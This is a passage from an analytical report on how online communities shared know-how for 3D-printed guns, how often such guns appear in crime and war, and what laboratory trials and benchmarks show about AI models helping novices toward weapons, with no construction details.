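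Those two mostly published variants of frames for parts-kit firearms, and the variants often differed only in appearance. Only four of the people with more than 20 entries concentrated on fully printed or hybrid guns. A count of entries is a crude measure of importance, but it suggests that very few people did the harder design work.

Veilleux-Lepage considers the Urutau the first design to use this way of working throughout, from the first idea to the publicity. The designer, in Brazil, worked with one person who wrote the documentation, another who managed the testing, and volunteers who fired the gun. The first testers became inactive, so the designer moved the project to Deterrence Dispensed's chat platform and found new ones. The FGC-9 had also been a joint effort, so the Urutau differs from it only in degree.

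### Why American hobbyists mattered

Testing is the hardest part of gun design to do in secret. It is loud, requires ammunition and somewhere to shoot, and can injure the tester if the design is bad. In much of the United States, a hobbyist can legally test a gun and post the video, so a designer in a stricter country could learn how the gun behaved without firing it. The Urutau's promoters turned this into a slogan: "Designed in Brazil, tested in America, and made in your home."

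By 2023, selected people commonly tested a plan and sent back corrections before its general release, according to Schaufelbühl and colleagues. The Urutau's release was delayed because the test manager had not finished reviewing the documentation. The designer also left out a capability shown in one of the promotional videos because it was unreliable, he could not test it to the group's standard, and the guide's writer worried about breaking American arms-export rules. Volunteers did this fairly ordinary quality control for a weapon that many of its intended users could not legally make.

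Revision continued after release. Veilleux-Lepage describes a small pistol released with a brief guide full of spelling mistakes. People downloaded the files nearly 2,000 times in the first 24 hours and began posting their own attempts and test videos. A better guide followed. American law also helped, because people are much more willing to publish a failed attempt when making the gun was not a crime.

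### Guides for beginners and answers to questions

About half of the plans in the 2023 survey came with instructions. Nearly three quarters of these instructions were plain text files of no more than a few pages. Longer manuals did not become common until 2019, and the one for the revised FGC-9 was 194 pages long. Duygu aimed to write for novices and for readers outside the United States, who might not be able to buy parts that were sold there.

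The Urutau's guide is shorter, at 105 pages, but Veilleux-Lepage thinks its numbered steps and line drawings set a new standard. It also has a section on faults and a four-page essay explaining the design choices. The essay may matter more than it seems, because a beginner with only a list of steps cannot tell a harmless mistake from a serious one. Knowing what each step is for gives them a chance of working it out.

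In the chatrooms, members helped with some of the problems that guides didn't cover. *The Future is Now* (Basra, 2022) gives the most detailed account of a learner there, which is also the most worrying. Jim Holmgren, a Swedish white nationalist, bought a printer in January 2021 and asked the group's members about printed guns and explosives. He also took part in rooms reserved for testers. His last user account recorded 129 visits between June and November, when police arrested him.

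The moderators apparently had no idea what he believed, because he never mentioned politics. Duygu had said in an interview that the group let everybody in and expelled people who revealed themselves as extremists. A forum that welcomes beginners without asking why they want to learn will sometimes teach people who intend harm, and this problem is older than printed guns. In 2002 an operative of the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba asked technical questions about a drone on a forum for remote-control toy enthusiasts.

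### Why strangers gave their time

Many participants like the guns as technical or aesthetic objects, according to *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* (Basra, 2024). Others join because they share the movement's central belief that everyone has a right to bear arms. Someone can easily have both motives, enjoying a technical problem while feeling that working on it also helps resist tyranny.

Speaking publicly as JStark, Duygu condemned racism and talked about defending the oppressed. But Basra used writing habits and personal details to link him to more than 700 anonymous posts, which included racist, antisemitic and misogynist abuse and threats to kill politicians. A friend told Basra that Duygu had never wanted to hurt anyone. It is unclear how many of his collaborators knew about the posts, and the group's rules barred politics from its chatrooms. GNET (2025), the research network that published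 Veilleux-Lepage's analysis, also found violent rhetoric among some people in the wider movement. Basra nonetheless thinks the vast majority of hobbyists don't intend to use their guns for terrorism.

Status mattered as well. The best-known designers got public praise for their work, and they cared about credit. They also enjoyed provoking opponents. After a US senator lobbied Twitter to ban the designer Ivan the Troll, Ivan came back under another alias and named a gun accessory after the senator.

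Money played a smaller but growing part. The Urutau's guide includes a request for donations. Wilson charges members of his site at least $60 a year, and designers associated with Deterrence Dispensed accuse him of profiting from their work. He replies that they want to make money from their own followers, and he published what he said was evidence of a $2,500 payment for the right to share the FGC-9 files. In September 2024 one of his rivals sued him for copyright infringement, even though the movement believes in free copying.

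An earlier lawsuit had shown how organised the movement was. Everytown sued over designs that used its name and logo, and the court files revealed that a registered non-profit corporation was behind the group's releases. Two of the corporation's three directors also held posts in other firearms businesses. So by 2024 the people in charge were no longer just strangers on the internet, though most readers of the guides still were.

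### Moving after removals

Walther recounts that within days of the Liberator files' release, the US State Department asked Wilson to take them down, but other sites already had copies. Later, YouTube and Reddit tightened their rules on gun content. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the community moved to file-sharing and chat services that accepted it, and lists this move among several possible reasons for the sharp rise in police cases from 2021.

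Removals were also uneven. Basra found instructional videos still on YouTube in 2024, although YouTube had taken down others that apparently taught nothing. One Reddit forum on printed guns had about 74,000 members in early 2023, years after Reddit changed its rules.

Moving made learning harder, however. The 2023 survey often found different information about the same gun in different places, because people had deleted, copied and altered the files. Its researchers had trouble keeping track of 45 separate sources, and a beginner would presumably have more trouble. Regulars know which version is current and where everybody has gone, so each move makes newcomers a little more dependent on finding someone to ask.

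### What people still had to learn by practice

The community dealt with the need for a gunsmith's skill in three ways. It wrote some of the skill down, including the order of the work, the common faults and the reasons for the design. It made some unnecessary by changing the gun, and much of the Urutau's reported advantage over the FGC-9 comes from dropping steps that required workshop skill. It left the rest to the maker, including adjusting the printer, recognising a bad print and judging whether the finished gun was safe to fire.

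The designers seem to agree that reading is not enough. The Urutau's manifesto urges readers to get hands-on experience by building guns, joining in testing and learning design software.

Veilleux-Lepage found no evidence that rebels in Myanmar had switched to the Urutau, although it is reportedly easier to make. He thinks this is probably because they had become proficient with the FGC-9. If so, much of what they had learned was specific to that design, and the Urutau's files did not provide the equivalent skill. He did not interview the rebels, so this is a guess, and they may have had other reasons, such as a stock of materials.

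Estimates of how long it takes to build a gun vary widely. Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026) describes how its writer built a working handgun in less than two hours. But that was in the United States, where anyone can buy most of a gun's parts ready-made. The Urutau's guide allows up to a week of full-time work for someone who already has the tools and materials. Neither figure includes time spent learning.

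### Looking for the failures

It is much harder to find out how many people used the community's help and failed than to describe the help it offered. Of the 186 cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected for their 2024 study, 164 were seizures. The researchers counted an object as a printed firearm if its maker meant it to fire, whether or not it could, so their data don't separate working guns from broken ones.

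Individual cases add detail that the totals lack. Dean Morrice's printed weapon did not work. Daniel Harris, a British extremist, tried to make an FGC-9 but produced nothing resembling a firearm. Holmgren had a printer for ten months and access to some of the most experienced people in the hobby, and Basra describes a house littered with parts for three designs but does not mention a finished gun. In June 2022, police in Western Australia seized a printed rifle along with metal parts that "could render the gun fully operational", according to The Conversation's *3D-printed guns are on the rise in Australia*, which suggests that it was not yet operational.

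Some of these men might have finished if the police had come later. They were also working in secret, in countries where they could not easily practise.

Better-equipped people have failed too. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* cites a laboratory study in which forensic researchers made Liberators on one type of printer. Some broke during assembly and none could fire. The researchers had the right files but had chosen an unsuitable printer, and copies made on other printers worked.

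Groups that can work openly seem to do better. An analyst writing for GNET (2023) looked at photographs of 11 printed guns that Myanmar's security forces had captured and thought them well made, despite the conditions in which rebels had probably produced them, though photographs can't show whether a gun is reliable. The case still fits Michael Kenney's point about terrorists who hide, because the rebels, unlike a lone extremist in a British suburb, could practise together out of reach of the police.

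People who give up before the police notice them leave even less trace. Basra could name perhaps one extremist known to have dropped the idea, the gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. He wrote twice in his diary about printing an accessory but never did. He could buy guns legally, so he is a better example of someone with little need to print than of someone who lacked the skill. Schaufelbühl and colleagues call for sociological research on the people who make these guns, which might also show how many beginners the guides and chatrooms taught.

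### Community help and AI help compared

An AI model could take over some of what the chatrooms did, but it would differ from them in four ways that matter when applying the gun case to AI.

The first is visibility to the police. Investigators can join a forum that is open to everyone, and researchers could study Deterrence Dispensed because so much of its activity was public. In practice this visibility often went unused. Holmgren asked questions for months in front of moderators who suspected nothing, and a payment company, not his posts, led police to Duygu. A company that runs an AI model can report what it sees to the police, but when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody else sees the conversation. AI help could therefore be more or less visible than a forum, depending on who runs the model. In any case, purchases and test firing can give a maker away.

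A model is more patient than volunteers and will answer the same question 50 times at any hour. Volunteers sleep, lose interest and get tired of beginners, and Duygu himself put people off with his manner. But the community also gave people reasons to keep going. Basra notes that Duygu's convictions hardened once he had others to discuss his ideas with, and Reason mentions a couple who met on a forum for printed guns and married. Each step in making a gun can discourage someone who is not very committed, and friends who expect to see the result may do more to keep that person going than a patient explanation would.

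It is harder to say whether a forum or a model gives more accurate advice. The person answering on a good forum has often made the thing in question, and others can object if the answer is wrong, though in worse forums rivals disparage each other's work and outdated files circulate as if they were current. A model can draw on far more knowledge than any one hobbyist, but it has not built the gun, and only the user reads its reply. A user who is a beginner may not notice a mistake. Controlled trials are the way to find out how well novices do with a model's advice.

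The community's clearest advantage over an AI model is its knowledge of recent failures. When a new design breaks, somebody posts a picture, others report the same fault, and the designer changes the files. This information reaches a model only if people publish it, and then only through later training or a web search. For guns the delay may be short, since hobbyists publish so much. Weapons that no one can legally make as a hobby have no hobbyist testers and few public reports of failures, so a model would provide much less of this information.

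## How many printed guns are made and used in crime and war

Nobody knows how many printed guns exist. In much of the United States, a hobbyist can legally make one without telling anyone, and people who make them illegally try to hide it. Most published figures therefore cover only the guns that police found and chose to report, which may be a small and unrepresentative share of those made. The figures still show that printed guns have become more common since about 2020 and that recorded shootings with them are rare.

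### The American figures

The largest official count is in ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, which reports that American police recovered 92,702 privately made firearms in crimes and submitted them to the agency for tracing from 2017 to 2023. The annual count rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 8,504 in 2020, 19,273 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023. News stories about 3D printing sometimes quote this rise. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) did so, but noted that the federal report gives no figure for printed guns. ATF writes that the first privately made guns police noticed were typically pistols made from kits, and that printed ones turned up more recently, so much of the growth probably came from kits.

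The series also includes conversion devices, small add-ons that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. They cannot fire by themselves, but American law treats each one as a machine gun, so ATF counts it as a privately made firearm. ATF traced 2,924 of these devices in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. Without them, the total fell 11%, from about 24,300 to about 21,700, while the published series was almost flat. These adjusted totals are rough, because ATF's breakdown by type of weapon lists fewer conversion devices. But the drop fits the decline in kit guns after new federal rules took effect in August 2022.

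Recording improved during the same years. ATF attributes part of the rise to police learning to recognise these guns, and believes departments have recovered many more than they submitted for tracing. A trace normally leads from a serial number to the first buyer, so an officer gains little by submitting a gun without a number. The Justice Department's auditors had found that police could not properly report printed guns in ATF's tracing system, and ATF changed the system in August 2024 so that they could. ATF had not published national figures for 2024 or later by 23 February 2026, according to its *Firearms Trace Data Reports*.

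The best American numbers for printed guns come from city police departments that shared their records with Everytown. WBHM's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* reports that police in 20 cities with five years of data recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. In New York City the number rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024. Everytown wants tighter gun laws, but the police did the counting. A more serious problem is that some of the tenfold rise may come from better recognition, since a department that starts to track printed guns has presumably also told its officers what to look for.

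In New York, 199 ghost guns of all kinds had been seized in 2026 by 10 August, up from 168 in the same period of 2025, Kriegstein reports. The police gave no separate number for printed guns.

### Lists of cases from around the world

No international body keeps an official count, so researchers compile lists of cases from news stories, police statements and court records. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, a 2024 study by Schaufelbühl and colleagues, found 186 cases between 2014 and August 2023. The count includes any illegal activity involving printed guns or parts, plus a few official buybacks. North America had 110 cases, Europe 45, Oceania 17, Asia 10 and South America 4. The researchers searched mainly in English, German, Spanish and French, which helps explain why they found none in Africa.

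Most of the 186 cases were seizures, and most seizures were small. Police found a single printed gun in about a third of the seizures, and more than ten guns in fewer than ten seizures. Three cases were buybacks. One participant boasted online of getting $21,000 in gift cards for printed guns and parts that had cost about $50 in materials, and the organisers then changed their rules. His haul is only one case on the list, but it would badly distort a count of guns.

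Rueben Dass's database at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore is broader, including any report of an arrest, a raid or the discovery of a printed gun or component. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* describes 165 cases from 2013 to March 2024, of which 60% were ordinary crime and 15% had links to terrorism. By August 2025 the database had 325 cases (Dass, 2025, *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns*). It is unclear how many of the 160 added cases were older ones that Dass had since found, so the near-doubling in 17 months does not show how fast cases are increasing.

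At least 80 of the cases, from 2018 onwards, involved people aged 24 or younger. This is about a quarter of the database, which may not be unusual for homemade guns. Where ATF knew the age of the person who had a privately made firearm in 2022 and 2023, 39% were under 25. Press reports often leave out a suspect's age, so the true share in Dass's database may be higher.

Two other counts deal with extremists. *Printing Terror*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, lists 35 far-right incidents from January 2017 to 1 June 2024, rising from one in 2017 to 11 in 2023. It includes people who had a right-wing motive and clearly intended to use the technology for guns or accessories. Having the files could be enough to be included. UNIDIR counts at least 52 incidents of "extremist engagement" with printed weapons between January 2017 and August 2025.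 It does not define engagement, which could mean anything from downloading a file to shooting someone.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATF | Privately made firearms recovered and traced in the US | 2017–2023 | 92,702 | No figure for printed guns |
| WBHM, from Everytown | Printed guns recovered in 20 US cities | 2020–2024 | 32 in the first year, 325 in the last | Police may have got better at spotting them |
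| *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* | Cases involving printed guns or parts | 2014–August 2023 | 186 | Depends on what police and press publish |
| *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* | Arrests, raids and discoveries | 2013–March 2024 | 165 | The same, and still being compiled |
| Dass | Cases involving people under 25 | 2018–August 2025 | At least 80 | Ages often missing |
| *Printing Terror* | Far-right incidents, including files alone | January 2017–June 2024 | 35 | Motive is often unclear for years |
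| UNIDIR | "Extremist engagement" | January 2017–August 2025 | At least 52 | No definition |

### Why the counts cannot be added together

The five lists of cases overlap, so their total of 518 counts some cases more than once. Dass's 165 cases are an early version of his 325, and the 80 youth cases come from the same database. The two counts of extremists start in the same month and presumably share many incidents.

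Even lists from different organisations can share data. The trade website 3DPrint.com counted at least 342 arrests between 2013 and mid-2024, including a record 142 in 2023, according to its column *Daring AM*. A later *Daring AM* column reports that Schaufelbühl and colleagues acknowledged the website for contributing data to their study, so its count is not a fully independent check on theirs.

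The lists also count different things, so a single raid could add one, five, seven or more than 300 to a total, depending on the unit. The October 2026 raid in Kaiapoi, New Zealand, would be one case in Dass's database and one arrest in 3DPrint.com's tally. New Zealand Police announced the seizure of "over 300 firearms, parts, and ammunition", of which five were working printed guns and two were cut-down firearms. The man they arrested faces seven counts of unlawfully possessing a pistol. Otago Daily Times' *'Consequences could be devastating'* (2026) described the seizure in its headline as "Hundreds of 3D-printed guns".

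Better reporting also makes it hard to measure growth. Police forces published few reports about printed guns before 2021 and many more afterwards, which brought more press coverage. Schaufelbühl and colleagues list this among the reasons why their cases jumped that year. An increase in printed guns is still the most likely explanation for much of the change, because records that do not depend on the press, from the American cities and Quebec's forensic laboratory, also show a rise. In Ontario, police submitted five privately made guns to the provincial tracing programme in 2020 and 213 in 2023. Nobody can work out from these sources how large the increase in printed guns was.

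### Printed guns among all crime guns

American police submitted 2,959,257 crime guns for tracing between 2017 and 2023, according to ATF, and about 3% of them were privately made. Everytown (2026) puts the share at 4%, and it is unclear why the two figures differ. Privately made firearms rose from about 0.5% of traces in 2017 to 4% in 2021. Printed guns must be a smaller share, since many privately made guns came from kits.

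Printed guns may have made up roughly 2% of the guns that New York City police seized in 2024. Police seized 123 printed guns that year. The estimate assumes that they seized about as many guns of all kinds in 2024 as in 2026, when they had seized more than 3,200 by 10 August, a pace of a little over 5,000 a year. Printed guns are a bigger problem in New York than in most American cities, so the national share is probably lower.

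Ordinary manufacturers supply most of the rest. Everytown (2025) analysed 349,322 crime guns from 52 cities and found that four companies had made 55% of those recovered in 2024. One of them, Glock, had made 24%.

Illegal gun trafficking in other regions is also much larger than the recorded use of printed guns. Police in Europe and Asia seized more than 2,800 illegal firearms in a two-week operation in 2026, according to INTERPOL's *Over 2,800 illegal firearms and 40,000 pieces of ammunition seized* (2026). Dass found 325 printed-gun cases worldwide over more than 12 years. A case can involve several guns and many cases go unreported, but the undercount would have to be very large to account for the difference.

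### From files to deaths

The largest numbers are for files, and nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded the Liberator's plans printed anything. Far-right extremists had a motive to go further, but 12 of the 35 incidents involving them in *Printing Terror* were limited to files. In 22, somebody tried to make or get a printed gun, and some of those attempts failed.

Nobody counts how many guns people print, but the size of a Reddit forum on printed guns, which had about 74,000 members in early 2023, gives some idea of the possible scale. If one member in 20 had made a single gun, that would be 3,700 guns, many of them legal and nearly all missing from every list of cases. This is only an illustration, since some members just read the posts and others own several printed guns. It suggests that hobbyists may have made far more guns than criminals have.

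Use is much rarer than possession. Somebody fired a gun in eight of the 186 cases collected by Schaufelbühl and colleagues, six of them in the United States. In two of the eight, the printed object was a conversion device on an ordinary gun, so at most six involved a printed firearm. Dass found eight shootings among his 80 youth cases, most of which he describes as unplanned or accidental.

The share of printed guns that get fired is probably higher than the figure of about 4% from these lists. Most cases are listed because the police raided someone, often before that person could use the weapon. After a shooting, police may never find the gun, and bullets from a printed gun can carry fewer of the marks that examiners use to identify a weapon. The lists therefore probably miss a larger share of shootings than of seizures. They also miss most legal hobbyists, who often fire their guns at targets.

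None of the datasets gives a total for deaths. Of the privately made firearms ATF traced, it linked 1,692 to homicides or attempted homicides and 4,106 to other violent crimes, together about 6%. Both figures include guns made from kits as well as printed guns. The clearest case of a death from a printed gun is the killing of Brian Thompson in 2024.

Researchers disagree about whether printed guns were used in an earlier attack, the 2019 shooting in Halle, in which two people died. Dass treats it as the first terrorist attack with guns that had printed components. Schaufelbühl and colleagues write that early reports of the attacker using such guns in the shooting "turned out to be untrue", and that news outlets corrected them. The attacker did own guns with some printed pieces, which he described in his manifesto. Dass's list of 20 far-right cases contains only one shooting, presumably this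 one, so if the correction is right, the list contains no shootings with printed guns.

Printed accessories may have contributed to more deaths than printed guns have. *Printing Terror* discusses Steven Carrillo, a US Air Force sergeant who killed two people in two attacks in California in 2020. He had bought from the West Virginia man who sold printed conversion devices, but the study excludes his case because it is unclear from court documents and press reports whether he used one in the attacks. Dass mentions fatal shootings in South Carolina and New Jersey involving 14-year-olds and pistols with conversion devices, but does not say whether the devices were printed.

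### Substitution where ordinary guns are scarce

Researchers who study suicide and homicide use the term "weapon substitution" when people lose access to one weapon and turn to another. If substitution explains printed guns, they should be most common where ordinary guns are hard to get. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, an American gun-control organisation, told WBHM that the pattern holds within the United States, with printed guns increasing fastest in the places with the strictest laws.

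International comparisons support the same conclusion. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found 0.10 cases per 100,000 people in Canada, 0.06 in Australia, 0.04 in New Zealand and 0.02 in the United States. The contrast between Canada and the United States is the most interesting, because police in both countries publicise such cases unusually often. But the study counts illegal activity, and a printed gun that is illegal in Ontario may be legal in Ohio, so some of the fivefold difference reflects differences in the law.

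The British figures have the same problem. The United Kingdom, which has a near-total ban on handguns, accounts for nine of the 35 incidents in *Printing Terror*, more than any other country. But three of the nine involved only files, which British prosecutors readily pursue under terrorism law when the suspect is an extremist. In a country with more permissive laws, those three cases might not have appeared in the data.

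Prices are better evidence of substitution, though few are available. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found four online offers of FGC-9s in Europe, at €900 to €2,500 each. That is expensive for a homemade gun, but less than the average price of a factory sub-machine gun on the dark web. Sellers would struggle to ask that much if their customers could easily get something better.

A scarcity of ordinary guns doesn't explain every case. *Printing Terror* found that many extremists printed guns to add to the ordinary ones they had, and that others did it for ideological reasons or to make money. Some people who lack a gun also decide against printing one. A 17-year-old in Singapore who planned to attack mosques had been in touch with an American gun maker, who suggested printing a weapon. According to Dass, the teenager did not follow the suggestion, citing "cost and technical issues". Singapore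 has some of the strictest gun laws in the world, so the teenager might have been expected to print a gun as a substitute for an ordinary one.

Where ordinary guns are easy to get, printing one usually takes more work and produces a worse weapon. Dass uses this to explain why jihadists have shown less interest than the far right, because their groups are mostly based in the Middle East and North Africa, where they can buy guns through smugglers. Elkind (2026), in *3D-Printed Warfare*, adds that jihadist propaganda aimed at lone attackers recommends knives and vehicles, which need no workshop and arouse little suspicion. Even so, jihadist interest is growing. A pro-ISIS outlet promoted the FGC-9 in October 2024, and the UN has reported that al-Shabaab, a Somali group with ready access to rifles, was experimenting with printing. Elkind expects printed guns to supplement jihadists' other weapons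 rather than replace them.

Even in a country with many guns, some people cannot easily buy one. ATF describes a convicted felon in Wisconsin, barred from owning firearms, whom investigators suspected of printing guns in a basement and trading them for methamphetamine. Such a person could probably also have obtained a factory-made gun illegally, which is why printed guns have added less to American crime than one might expect from the number of willing buyers.

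### Whether Myanmar's rebels relied on printed guns

The war in Myanmar is the strongest evidence that printed guns matter militarily, but the lists of cases are a poor guide to how many were used there. Schaufelbühl and colleagues have two entries from the war, one for reports that rebels were using the FGC-9 and one for a video that allegedly showed it in combat. Either entry could represent a handful of guns or hundreds. Dass recorded enough cases there to raise the total for Asia, but does not say how many guns they involved. Counting reported cases works tolerably for police raids but fails in a war, where nobody publicly reports each weapon.

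The rebels clearly had a reason to print guns, since they could not buy enough factory weapons. It is less clear whether they came to depend on printed guns or used them only until they had something better.

They use the guns for training and for capturing arms from soldiers, which favours the second answer. If fighters use printed guns mainly to get better ones, they should need the printed guns less as they succeed. The FGC-9 also fires pistol ammunition, so a fighter who has captured an army rifle has little reason to take the printed gun into open battle. Someone might still keep it for training, for guard duty or for an unarmed comrade.

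The rebels' apparent lack of interest in the newer Urutau is compatible with either answer. Veilleux-Lepage's explanation is that they were already proficient with the FGC-9, which implies that they were still making it. But they might instead have ignored the Urutau because they had captured enough rifles and no longer cared much about printed guns.

The 11 captured guns in the photographs that GNET's analyst examined show that printed guns reached areas where the army was operating, but not what share of the rebels carried one. To find out, researchers would need inventories from the same rebel units in different years, or the army's full lists of captured weapons. If printed guns were common in 2021 and rare a few years later, while captured rifles multiplied, the rebels had replaced their printed guns with rifles.

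In Ukraine, where the army has factory rifles, Schaufelbühl and colleagues found people printing components for munitions dropped from drones, but no printed guns. People at war who have ordinary guns seem to use their printers for things that are harder to get. On this limited evidence, Myanmar's rebels probably used printed guns as a stopgap until they could replace them with ordinary ones. The printed guns may still have been important, especially at the start, when some fighters would otherwise have had no gun.

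## Whether AI can supply the missing know-how

The warning about AI assumes that a model can do for other weapons what guides and chatrooms did for beginners who wanted to print a gun. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly in biology, either by giving models written questions or by giving people a model and seeing what they can do in a laboratory. Models do very well on the written questions, but people who used them in the laboratory gained much less than those scores had led experts to expect.

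### How to measure uplift

Uplift is what AI adds beyond the best other help available. For most people that help is the internet, so a trial needs a comparison group that can use search engines, textbooks and videos but no AI. Without that group, researchers would credit the model with what its users could have learned elsewhere.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, in which 153 novices had either AI models and the internet or only the internet. In the AI group, 69% managed to keep a batch of cells growing, a skill that biologists usually learn from a mentor, but so did 55% of the internet-only group. The 69% figure would have been alarming without this comparison, which suggests that most of the people who succeeded with AI would probably have succeeded without it.

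Researchers report uplift as either a ratio or a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. If AI raises the share of people who succeed from 1% to 4%, or from 20% to 80%, the ratio is four in both cases, but the first increase adds three capable people per hundred and the second adds 60. Estimating how many people could make a weapon therefore requires the starting level as well as the ratio.

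"Ordinary internet access" without AI is also becoming an artificial condition. Search engines now show AI answers above their results, and Hong and colleagues had to block these for the internet group. A person planning an attack in 2026 would have no reason to avoid them. Comparison with an AI-free group still measures how much AI has added in total, but it is a poor measure of how much the newest model adds beyond last year's.

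### Written tests

The best-known written test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025), on which models outscored virologists. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. Experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly.

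OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. The experts scored low even though people who run virology laboratories evidently solve most of their problems in the end. Part of the reason is probably the format, in which several answers to a question can be right at once. Experts at work can also look at the sample again, ask a colleague, or try something and see what happens.

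When AI models scored below experts on written tests, companies could reasonably argue that the models would not help anyone very much. METR points out that this argument no longer works because models now beat experts on most such tests. But a high score doesn't prove that a model would enable a novice to make a weapon. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues published in August 2026, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks.

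Newer tests go beyond answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents that use software to carry out multi-step tasks requiring both biology and programming. The leading models match or exceed human experts, although some of the comparisons rest on few experts. The researchers also had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot, which then completed a routine DNA procedure. This result matters for the argument about tacit knowledge because a robot does not depend on a person's manual skill, but it does require a well-equipped laboratory, which few novices have.

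### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues tried to find out whether high scores on such tests lead to success in the laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned the novices, most of them undergraduates, to the two groups. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

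Participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus. Three of the tasks counted as the core. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

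AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Its users successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Their range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

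The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and 153 people would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend, which is fair, though the trend is not an established effect.

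Some of the study's conditions made the work easier than a real attempt would be, and others made it harder. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project, so the few who finished had not shown that they could build a virus by themselves. But participants could work only 20 hours a week for eight weeks and were not allowed to study the subject at home, while someone determined to make a weapon could take much longer.

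The trial is also limited as evidence about the gun case because both groups could read online forums but could not post on them or contact anyone for help. It therefore compared AI with reading and watching videos. Beginners in Deterrence Dispensed's chatrooms had something better, since they could describe a problem to someone who had already solved it. The most important question for the warning about AI is whether a model can replace such a person. Testing this would require a third group with access to experienced people.

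### What forecasters expected of the novices

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people who predicted the trial's results in advance: 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks.

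| Who | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst forecasts, mainly because they overestimated beginners. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected the rate to double. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, this result is only suggestive, but it runs against the idea that experts habitually underestimate amateurs, as several experts did with printed guns.

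The result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only a little. They had put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, at 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found 25% of people succeeding with AI and 5% without. They therefore thought a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the risk, which is consistent with the view that skill is only one of several barriers.

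### Why good answers did not lead to good results

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstate how useful models are to novices, because experts write the questions. Experts include the relevant details and use the right terms, but a novice may not know which details matter. Novices also can't easily tell good advice from bad, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected.

The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to move your hands and what a healthy sample looks like. Models can examine photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced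 that models would have helped them.

Some of the advice was also wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a new analysis of the trial's records by SecureBio and RAND, looked closely at how participants chose the right materials and method before starting work at the bench, a step that needed no manual skill. According to the original paper, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. This made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

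The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their final attempt, only 29 people were using both the right materials and a method that could work. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the manual part was about 41%, roughly double what the original figures implied. That may overstate the rate for the whole group, because people who chose the right materials and method were probably also more careful at the bench.

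This finding weakens the reassuring reading of the trial. A better chatbot might not have helped the novices much if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill, but a more accurate one could have helped if they failed partly because the chatbot was wrong. SecureBio's researchers have taken a side in the dispute over tacit knowledge (in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak call inexperience a weak defence), but the notebooks are good evidence whatever one thinks of that position.

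Written tests also tend to present cleaner evidence than scientists get in the lab. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, notes that real work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Tests built from the figures in published papers may miss this, because scientists choose those figures for their clarity.

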